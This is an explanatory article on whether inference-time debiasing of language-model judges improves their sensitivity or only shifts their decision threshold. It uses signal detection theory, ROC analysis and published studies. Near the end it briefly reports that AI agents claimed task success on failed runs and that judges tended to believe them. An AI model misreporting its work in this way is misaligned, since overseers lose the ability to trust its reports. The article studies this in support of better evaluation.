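# Does Inference-Time Debiasing Make a Language-Model Judge More Discerning, or Only Move Its Threshold?

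## Sensitivity and decision criterion in a language model that grades answers

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually those of another language model. Developers use judges to rank models, filter training data, supply the reward during training and audit the output of automated systems. Human graders are slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly for stories or instructions.

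Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, answers with fake references or rich formatting, and their own answers, according to the literature that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews. In CoBBLEr, a 2024 benchmark of six cognitive biases from that literature, about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias.

Many teams debias a judge at inference time, without retraining it, by rewording its prompt, calling it more than once or editing its internal activations. Proponents usually report that the judge's accuracy went up or that some measure of bias went down. Either result can occur because the judge has become better at telling good answers from bad ones, or only because it has become more likely to reject answers. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures these two changes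 separately.

### Three formats and the usual corrections

Most prompts require the judge to give a score, a verdict or a choice. Scores run from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, sometimes with separate marks for accuracy or coherence before the overall score. A verdict is a yes or no, such as whether to accept an answer or whether an article supports a sentence. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues distinguish comparisons with two options, those that also allow a tie, and those with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". They report that judges agree with people more closely on pairwise comparisons than on scores.

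A pass mark turns a judge's scores into verdicts. How hard that mark is to reach depends on the judge, since one model's 4 may be another's 3. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) accounts for such differences with a statistical model from educational testing. In the study, 17 open-weight models rated news summaries from 1 to 5, and the statistical model was used to estimate each rater's severity and the boundaries between neighbouring scores. Each boundary is equivalent to the single threshold of a yes-or-no judge.

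Most of the corrections require few resources. To correct for position bias, evaluators usually run each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declare a tie or ask a person to decide if the preference flips. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares nine strategies on five models, identifies swapping as the most common. For length bias, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise padding, or cutting both answers to at most 120% of the shorter one's length. The same protocol gives the judge a scoring rubric and a reference answer. Other prompts warn the judge about a specific bias, or tell it to ignore citations, reason step by step, decide conservatively, or solve the problem before grading. Extra calls can be used to have the same judge review its verdict, or to pool the votes of several judges. Activation steering leaves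 the prompt unchanged and adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs.

### Two distributions and a threshold

We can model a judge that accepts or rejects answers as reducing the evidence that each answer is good to a single number, then accepting the answer if that number exceeds a threshold. Correct answers produce more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because a clumsy correct answer can produce less evidence than a polished wrong one.

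The hit rate H is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Together they make up the judge's operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

If the evidence for each group follows a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same spread, H and F are enough to reconstruct the whole picture. The tool for this is z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Put the average wrong answer at 0 and the threshold at t. A share F of wrong answers lies above t, so t = −z(F). The average correct answer lies at some distance d' above 0, and a share H of correct answers exceeds t, so d' − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives

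d' = z(H) − z(F).

This is the judge's sensitivity, the distance between the two averages in units of their common spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, t − d'/2, which works out at

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A positive c means the judge is reluctant to accept answers, and a negative c means it is lenient. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models act or hold back.

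The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats errors as the signal, so rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. This reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d', so the judges the paper calls "more negative" are the strict ones. In medicine, and in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone rather than d'. Any judge can reach a 100% hit rate in this sense by accepting every answer.

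If the two distributions stay fixed and the threshold moves from one end to the other, the operating points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. For a judge with no discernment, the curve is the diagonal, where H equals F. The curve of a better judge bows further toward the top left corner, where the judge would accept every correct answer and no wrong one. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. It equals the probability that a random correct answer produces more evidence than a random wrong one.

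### A stricter prompt that teaches the judge nothing

A lenient judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, its d' is 1.53 and its c is −0.51. If adding a strict instruction to its prompt lowers the acceptance rates to 60% and 10%, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is still 1.53 but c is now +0.51. The instruction has raised the judge's threshold by about one standard deviation without changing how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

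Accuracy can still improve considerably. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The lenient judge accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and rejects 480 of the 800 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 66%. The strict version accepts only 120 correct answers but rejects 720 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Reporting this 18-point gain as better judgement would be a mistake. A program that rejected every answer would score 80%, well above the lenient judge.

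The gain also comes with collateral errors, which are verdicts that were right before the correction and wrong after it. The strict prompt rejects at least 60 correct answers that the lenient prompt accepted, but it fixes 240 verdicts on wrong answers, so it helps overall here. If most of the answers were correct, it would introduce far more errors than it fixed. The table shows five operating points on the same ROC curve, all with a d' of 1.53; the lenient and strict prompts are the second and fourth rows.

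| Criterion c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if 20% are correct | Accuracy if 50% are correct | Accuracy if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.29 | 98% | 70% | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| −0.51 | 90% | 40% | 66% | 75% | 84% |
| 0 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| +0.51 | 60% | 10% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| +1.29 | 30% | 2% | 84% | 64% | 44% |

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that rates damaged buildings, describes the opposite case to the strict prompt. If many buildings in a benchmark deserve the worst rating, Red, a model can gain accuracy just by assigning Red more readily, while its discrimination stays flat or gets worse.

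Moving the threshold can still be useful. The best threshold depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers and on how bad each kind of error is, and a judge may start out far from it. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate criterion is the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct answers, divided by d'. For the example judge on the mostly wrong batch, this criterion is 0.90 and gives an accuracy of about 85%. The judge would need more sensitivity to do better.

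The pass rate, the share of answers that a judge accepts, is even less informative than accuracy. On the same batch, the lenient judge passes 50% of the answers. The strict one passes 20%, which matches the share that is correct only because its 80 wrongful acceptances cancel its 80 wrongful rejections. Lee and colleagues show how to correct an average for such errors afterward by estimating H and F on a sample that people have labelled, subtracting F from the pass rate and dividing by H − F. For the lenient judge, that gives (0.50 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 20%, the correct share. The calculation is useful for estimating a model's average score, but it changes no individual verdict and so doesn't help someone decide which answers to keep.

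### The same arithmetic on real judges

Real judges can be far more lenient than the invented one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Human experts had already marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and over 75% of the invalid feedback. A judge that accepted exactly 96% and 75% would have a d' of 1.08 and a c of −1.21.

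Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid feedback than any other judge in that experiment. It accepted 46.5% of the invalid items and 83.8% of the valid ones, which gives a d' of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. It was therefore stricter than a judge at the bounds but no more discerning. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and on that mix its accuracy would be about 82%, compared with 91% for the judge at the bounds and 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

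Pooling votes did slightly better. Jain and colleagues rejected an item whenever four of the 14 judges rejected it, which let through 95.5% of the valid feedback and 69.1% of the invalid feedback. These rates give a d' of 1.20 and a c of −1.10. This looks like a small but real gain in sensitivity, though the judge at the bounds is a rough stand-in for any actual model, and the researchers used labelled data to choose the threshold of four. Pooling can add information only if the judges make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes within juries of a single Qwen3 model at between 0.94 and 0.97, so extra votes in those juries would add little information.

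Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, calculated d' and c directly. They gave 14 judges that can read images 180 questions with candidate answers, 84 correct and 96 wrong, then attached a plausible explanation to each answer. The average criterion, c, fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation. Average d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with confidence intervals that include zero. Accuracy fell less than two percentage points from 58.3%, although the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

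Averages over the 14 judges can hide differences between them. With explanations, Gemma 3-27B became more accurate but rejected fewer wrong answers, and Cai and colleagues use it to show how accuracy can mask worse error detection. However, its published rates imply that its sensitivity also rose. Without explanations, it accepted 66.7% of correct answers and 59.4% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.19 and a c of −0.33. With step-by-step explanations, it accepted 90.5% and 67.7%, which gives a d' of 0.85 and a c of −0.88. The samples are small and each d' has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the size of the rise is uncertain. A judge that accepts more wrong answers has not necessarily become less discerning, because sensitivity also depends on how many correct answers it accepts.

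### Choosing between two answers

A pairwise judge has evidence about two answers, and if it has no lean toward either position it picks the answer with more. Suppose that one answer in each pair is correct and the other wrong. The difference between their evidence averages d' in favour of the correct one. Its spread is √2, because it combines the variation of two independent quantities. The judge chooses correctly whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability

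Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the reverse of z. At a d' of 1 this gives 76%, the figure that *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* reports for people who must say which of two intervals contained a signal. At a d' of 1.53 it gives 86%. It is also the AUC, since picking the better of a random correct and a random wrong answer is precisely what the AUC measures.

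For this reason psychologists often treat forced choice as free of any criterion, but that is true only if the chooser favors neither position. A preference for the first position acts as a bonus for whichever answer appears there, and that bonus is a criterion. One can measure this preference by counting "first" as the yes response, as *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination* does in a listening experiment. Choosing the first pair of notes is a hit when its interval is larger and a false alarm when the second pair's interval is larger. A negative bias value then means a lean toward the first pair.

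Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 95% of the pairs where the first is better and in 30% of those where the second is better. The corresponding z values are 1.64 and −0.52, and dividing their difference, 2.17, by √2 gives a d' of 1.53. The listening experiment skips this division, so pairwise values of d' from different papers may differ by a factor of 1.41 for that reason alone. The usual formula gives a criterion of −0.56. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge's accuracy is 82.5%; with the same d' but no bias toward the first answer, it would be 86%. If the better answer always came first, the biased judge's accuracy would be 95%.

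Researchers more often report a simpler measure, the position flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap positions. The judge just described would flip on 25% of pairs if its evidence about each answer stayed the same in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the rate was 32% for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the stronger MiniMax models. The flip rate does not measure the lean alone, because a neutral judge with noisy evidence also flips on close pairs. Repeating the test in the same order does not reveal the lean either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks position A, which has perfect repeatability but a d' of zero.

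Allowing ties adds a second threshold. The judge picks an answer if the evidence favours it by enough, and otherwise declares a tie. If the neutral judge with a d' of 1.53 declares a tie whenever the difference in evidence between the two answers is smaller than one standard deviation of the evidence for a single answer, it ties on 32% of the pairs. It is right on 95% of the rest, up from 86% without ties, although its evidence is the same. An accuracy figure that leaves out ties can therefore rise simply because the judge declares more of them.

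### Origins and assumptions

Signal detection theory grew out of wartime and post-war radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a general mathematical treatment, and Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the idea to human vision. The classic statement is David Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Green and Swets objected that older methods of measuring perception could not separate what people were able to detect from how willing they were to say so. Many experimenters take their formulas from Macmillan and Creelman's handbook *Detection Theory*; *The Composite Effect Is Face-Specific in Young but Not Older Adults* cites it by page for both d' and c. The pairwise version predates radar, since Gustav Fechner reasoned this way in 1860 about people comparing weights, and Louis Thurstone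 extended the method to preferences in 1927.

Human graders are a closer precedent for language-model judges than radar operators are. Lawrence DeCarlo built a signal detection model of essay raters in 2005. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, 2025) describes the model's two parameters for each rater, one for severity and one for the ability to discriminate between levels of quality.

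The equal-variance formulas make assumptions that may fail for a language model. They assume that the evidence varies along one dimension and is normally distributed. They also assume that the two distributions have the same spread. If the spreads differ, d' changes as the threshold moves, and only a full ROC curve can separate a change in sensitivity from a shift in threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fits such curves. Finally, the formulas assume that a single threshold applies to every answer. A bias toward a cue such as length raises the evidence for only some answers, so modeling it also requires a weight for the cue. In people, part of the spread comes from noise in the nervous system. A judge that runs deterministically has no such noise, so its spread comes entirely from differences among the answers, and its d' depends on the test set as well as the judge.

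Every summary of H and F assumes a model, including the ones that look neutral. *Judging the Judges* (2024) treats leniency as guessing, with the judge getting some share of the answers right and calling the rest "correct" with a fixed probability. Under that model, H − F measures discernment. In the worked example, H − F is 0.50 for both the lenient and strict prompts, so the guessing model and signal detection theory agree that the judge is equally discerning under both. If an even more lenient prompt led the judge to accept 98% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, d' would still be 1.53, but H − F would drop to 0.28. Under the guessing model, that drop would mean the judge had become much less discerning.

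Because z is infinite at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, the usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total. A judge that accepts all 20 correct answers then gets a z of about 2.0, and one that accepts all 200 gets about 2.8, so sample size alone changes d' by 0.8. The five judges tested by Chen and colleagues were close to this ceiling, together catching more than 99% of the planted errors. Nearly all the change the study could observe was therefore in the rate of wrongful rejections, which rose from 58% to 96% in one judge as the account attached to each answer grew more detailed.

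The assumption that matters most for debiasing is that d' stays constant when the threshold moves. In experiments with people, the experimenter changes the rewards or the share of signals and leaves the stimulus alone. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, notes that d' stayed constant in a very large number of such experiments, which is good evidence that people can move a threshold without altering what they perceive. This may not hold for a prompted model, because the instruction and the answer enter it as one text. A new instruction may change how the model reads the answer as well as how much evidence it requires, so d' needs to be measured each time the prompt changes.

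All of these numbers also require labels, because someone has to decide which answers are good before anyone can count a hit. Chen and colleagues planted the errors themselves, Cai and colleagues used the answer keys of existing datasets, and Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that any disagreement among the humans has already been resolved. When writing has no answer key, the label is usually someone's preference. If the people who supplied the labels liked long answers, a judge that has stopped rewarding length will have a lower d' against those labels, even if it has become better at judging quality.

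## Drawing the full ROC curve: the sampling-temperature experiment

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates gives a single point on a judge's ROC curve, and calculating d' from that point requires assuming the shape of the rest. A judge that grades on a scale gives more points, because every mark on the scale can serve as a pass mark. Setting the pass mark at 5 gives one pair of rates, setting it at 4 gives another, and so on down the scale. Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives an AUC without any assumption about the shape of the two distributions.

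In March 2026 Cacioli used this method to test whether changing the sampling temperature moves a language model's threshold without changing its sensitivity. The models answered trivia questions and did not grade anyone, but the result still bears on judges, because every claim that a correction "only shifts the threshold" depends on the same separation of threshold from sensitivity.

### 168,000 answers at seven temperatures

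A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by converting a raw score x for every candidate into a probability. The temperature T divides the scores first:

p_i = exp(x_i/T) / Σ_j exp(x_j/T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's highest-scoring token, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. Temperature doesn't change the raw scores, so Cacioli compared it to the rewards that experimenters vary to move people's thresholds.

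The three models were small and open: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0, for a total of 168,000 answers. A program marked them right or wrong. Cacioli used the average log-probability that the model gave to an answer's tokens as the evidence for that answer, and sorted these values into 20 bins to get the points of the ROC curve.

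Cacioli registered a prediction before collecting the data. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, the AUC would stay constant to within 0.016 and c would change steadily. Instead the AUC rose with temperature for every model on both datasets, by 0.071 to 0.146 over the full range. The criterion rose as well. These are the TriviaQA results at the two extremes:

| Model | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2.0 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2.0 |
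|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Accuracy fell in all six cases. Llama-3-8B-Base answered 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

The change in c is hard to interpret, because the models never accepted or rejected anything. Cacioli set the bin edges at a temperature of 1.0 and kept them for the other six temperatures, so c depends on where the log-probabilities fall relative to those edges. If every answer's log-probability drops, c rises just as it would if a judge had raised its threshold.

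### Why the AUC rose while accuracy fell

Cacioli explains the failed prediction by the fact that temperature, unlike a change of rewards, changes the answer itself. The higher AUC reflects a wider separation between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, not an increase in the models' knowledge.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and that a random correct answer has a higher log-probability than a random wrong one 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. At a high temperature, 250 of the 600 correct answers become wrong because the model happens to draw an unlikely token. These slips have low log-probabilities, so a random remaining correct answer has a higher log-probability than a random slip 95% of the time. Averaged over all 650 wrong answers, the AUC is now (400 × 0.75 + 250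 × 0.95)/650, or 0.83. Accuracy has fallen from 60% to 35%, but the AUC has risen because many of the errors are now easy to spot.

The experiment also shows that sensitivity depends heavily on the choice of wrong answers. Cacioli had each model compute the log-probability of the correct answer and of its own wrong answer to the same question. In most conditions, sensitivity was near zero. When randomly chosen wrong answers replaced the model's own, and the model and correct answers stayed the same, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. Log-probability reflects fluency as well as truth, so it does little to separate a model's own fluent mistakes from correct answers.

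A judge should therefore grade the same answers before and after a correction. If a team regenerates the answers between runs, the AUC may rise just because the new wrong answers are worse. Refusals can have a similar effect by removing items from the test. In a small side test, a system prompt that urged caution led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral to refuse 8.0%. The prompt did not simply shift the threshold, since sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25 while the criterion moved by at most 0.11. Cacioli suspects that the prompt disrupted the models' processing.

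### When one operating point misleads

The equal-variance d' can rank two observers the wrong way round. In an example from *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), Tim recognises 90% of the objects he has seen before but also calls 50% of the new ones "old". John's rates are 80% and 15%. Tim's d' is 1.28 and John's is 1.88, so John seems to have the better memory.

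The hypothetical data also include a rating of how familiar each object felt, on a six-point scale. If Tim says "old" only at the fourth level or above, as John does, his hit rate becomes 85% and his false-alarm rate 10%. He now beats John on both, and his d' is 2.32. Across the five possible thresholds, Tim's d' ranges from 0.97 to 2.32, although his memory is the same.

A difference in spread is enough to cause this problem. Suppose that the evidence for wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for correct answers has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1/s. The hit and false-alarm rates then satisfy

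z(H) = sμ + s·z(F).

Plotting z(H) against z(F), which psychologists call the z-ROC, gives a straight line with slope s. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, and a slope below 1 means that correct answers vary more. The d' calculated from a single point is z(H) − z(F) = sμ − (1 − s)·z(F), which depends on F, and therefore on the threshold, unless s is 1.

With μ at 2 and s at 0.6, the same judge produces these results at three thresholds:

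| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Equal-variance d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85.3% | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.71 | 1.46 |
| 2% | 48.7% | 2.02 | 1.46 |

A strict prompt that moved the judge from the first row to the second would only have moved its threshold, by about one standard deviation. The judge's sensitivity would still seem to have risen by 0.41, which is (1 − s) times that movement. If the slope s were above 1, the same prompt would seem to have made the judge less discerning.

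The measure in the last column, d_a, allows for unequal spreads. It divides the distance between the two means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, which works out at

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F)).

When s is 1 this reduces to d'. If both distributions are normal, the AUC equals Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.85 for this judge.

Calculating d_a requires the slope, and the slope requires at least two points on one curve. The strict and lenient versions of a prompt cannot supply these points, because the dispute is about whether they share a curve. We can still calculate the slope of the line that would join them by dividing the change in z(H) by the change in z(F). If that slope were 0.6, a threshold shift alone could explain the change. For Gemma 3-27B, whose d' rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when plausible explanations accompanied the answers, the required slope is about 4. Unequal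 spreads are unlikely to explain a slope that steep, but sampling error could. This check also assumes that the z-ROC is straight, which is not true of Tim's.

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. The slopes were between 0.54 and 0.84 at a temperature of 1.0, and as low as 0.52 at lower temperatures. At a slope of 0.52, the evidence for correct answers would be almost twice as spread out as the evidence for wrong ones. The slope for human recognition memory is typically about 0.80.

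Psychologists have disputed results for this reason before. People's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones seemed to depend on whether they believed the conclusion. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss evidence that this apparent dependence may be an artefact of an inappropriate linear measure. For researchers who only want to know which condition gives better performance, Brady and colleagues recommend a task in which participants choose between two items, or a full ROC curve if the task has to be yes or no. Kornbrot compared several methods on confidence ratings and found that area-based measures were the most consistent.

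### Bins, labels and intervals

Even an AUC can come out too low if the scores provide too few useful thresholds, because the straight lines between points cut off part of a curved ROC. For the lenient judge of the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the true AUC is 0.86. Drawing the curve through that one point gives 0.75, while using five well-spaced points gives 0.85. A judge that uses more of its scale after a change of prompt can therefore gain AUC without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Language models often use little of a scale. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that over 78% of the confidence ratings that models gave between 0 and 100 fell on three round numbers.

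This seems to have affected the temperature experiment. Its 20 bins were equally wide, and at low temperatures many of them were nearly empty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, d_a barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.50, which corresponds to an AUC rising from 0.84 to 0.86, but the AUC measured from the bins rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The two calculations agree much better for Llama-3-8B-Base, where the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.87 based on d_a and from 0.75 to 0.86 based on the bins.

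Mistral was the worst affected. Its AUC at a temperature of 1.0 was 0.713 in March and 0.855 in a later analysis of the same trials with the same scoring method. This casts doubt on Cacioli's view that Mistral's AUC was robust, though Cacioli did warn that its d_a was unreliable with equal-width bins.

In July 2026 Cacioli published a revision of that later analysis, adding a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and using bins that each held an equal number of answers at a temperature of 1.0. The revision measured how much information a model's log-probabilities carry about whether its answers are correct, as a share of the total uncertainty. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this share stayed nearly flat for three of the four models while their accuracy fell. Only Llama-3-8B-Base's log-probabilities became much more informative. The rise in sensitivity with temperature is therefore well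 supported for the base model, but may be largely due to the binning for the other two original models.

The slopes changed too. In July they ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base, so the base model's wrong answers varied more than its correct ones, the reverse of the March finding. March had given a hint of this, because fitting the whole curve by maximum likelihood produced a slope of 1.17 for that model, although a straight line through its points produced 0.78. The slopes vary too much to assume a standard value for a new language-model judge.

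Part of the revision came from better labels. The original program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers and often missed a correct one inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human verdicts, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In March, Cacioli had argued that such misses would affect all conditions alike. With the corrected labels, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, but its d_a fell from 1.48 to 1.12, below Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 1.35. The March paper had called Mistral the more capable discriminator. A scorer that penalises long answers would be especially harmful in a study of length bias, because its errors would depend on the same cue that the debiasing targets.

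Psychologists call the half-case fix for rates of 0% or 100% the log-linear correction. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared it with a rule that adjusts only rates of exactly 0% or 100%. The log-linear correction treats both sides of a before-and-after comparison alike, but it doesn't make up for a small sample. If a judge accepts all 30 correct answers before debiasing and 29 afterward, that single verdict lowers the estimated d' by 0.48.

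Cacioli estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeating the whole calculation on each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Mistral's d_a at the lowest temperature was 1.86, with an interval from 1.51 to 4.55, which is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless. A comparison of two prompts should resample the answers and keep both verdicts on each answer together, since some answers are hard under either prompt. The interval covers only sampling error, so a later result can fall far outside it. Mistral's March AUC was 0.713, with an interval from 0.702 to 0.724, and its later AUC was 0.855.

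A claim that a correction left sensitivity unchanged needs an equivalence test. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will miss most real changes. The researcher first sets the largest change, in either direction, that would be too small to matter, then checks that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that bound. Cacioli derived the bound of 0.016 from simulations before running the experiment. Many judge studies are too small for a bound that tight. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, an AUC of 0.86 has a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so the test could succeed only if the scores before and after the correction were almost perfectly correlated.

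### Correcting the pass rate instead of the judge

Lee and colleagues use H and F to correct a judge's pass rate. On the earlier batch where 20% of the answers are correct, their correction recovers the 20% from the pass rate under either the lenient or the strict prompt, though it doesn't change any verdict. Developers who only need to know the share of correct answers can therefore worry much less about the judge's threshold.

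Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw pass rate overestimates the share of correct answers when that share is below 75% and underestimates it when the share is above 75%. Even if a batch had no correct answers, the judge would pass 30% of it. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the ordinary confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true share of correct answers. An interval that also allowed for the uncertainty in H and F contained it about 95% of the time.

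The labels are the main expense. With that judge and a raw pass rate of 30%, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 takes about 200 labelled answers, however many unlabelled ones the judge grades. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about four times as many to wrong answers as to correct ones. The threshold also affects how many labels are needed. On the batch with 20% correct answers, with the labels split equally, their variance formula implies that the lenient prompt needs about 2.3 times as many labels as the strict one for the same precision, although the two are equally discerning.

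People could also ignore the judge and label a random sample of the test answers themselves. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time, a d' of about 2.1, before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, reached the required level, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

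The method assumes that H and F are the same on the labelled sample and the test set. The share of correct answers may differ between the two, but if the answers also differ in length or style, a biased judge's H and F can differ too. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group, and averaging the results.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

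Psychologists have already debated whether training makes people more discerning or only moves their threshold. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn the techniques of misinformation by producing it. Early studies asked people to rate news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing, and reported that they trusted fake news less afterward. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) drew ROC curves from the ratings in five of these studies.

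In one group of 96 players, the AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference well within chance, while an index of response bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24, a shift toward calling everything false. In another experiment, the AUC stayed at 0.88 while the bias index went from −0.16 to 0.14. The largest study, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, but used only three fake items and two true ones. In one test of *Go Viral!*, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from fake.

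They also point out that measured bias can change even when people's thresholds don't, for example if a game makes every news item seem less true. The earlier studies had mostly compared average ratings. Higham shows that the gap between the average ratings of true and fake items depends on where people place their thresholds, so it can grow without any gain in discernment. The same problem affects a judge's average scores for good and bad answers.

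Later, larger analyses disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without adding bias. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 participants, found that such training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without changing their criterion.

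Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group, while an independent study found more scepticism but no better discrimination. If the group's fake items share obvious signs of falsity, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and the 33 experiments would then be much weaker evidence than 33 independent ones. The same doubt applies to a debiasing prompt tested only on errors that its developers planted.

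## Prompts that make a judge stricter, more lenient or differently toned

Telling a judge to be stricter is the correction most likely to move only its threshold. The instruction doesn't name a feature of the answer, as an instruction to ignore citations does, or describe what a correct answer looks like. In experiments with strict, lenient, rude and polite prompts, the threshold moved, sometimes a long way. Some judges also seem to have lost sensitivity, possibly because the new wording changed the question they were answering.

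### Most judges start out lenient

In Jain and colleagues' student-feedback experiment, all 14 judges were lenient, and a majority vote did not help. It rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, less than the four-vote veto did, because a majority is even more likely than a single judge to accept an item that most judges accept.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in 27 judges on a different task, assessing 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones. Human annotators had labelled 57% of the runs as failures. The judges were much more likely to pass a failed run than to fail a successful one, especially when the agent had announced that the task was complete. On the 284 hardest recordings, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%.

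Sun and colleagues also found that the judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. That part of the leniency comes from the agent's claim of success. A higher threshold would be a poor remedy for it, because it would reject real successes along with false ones.

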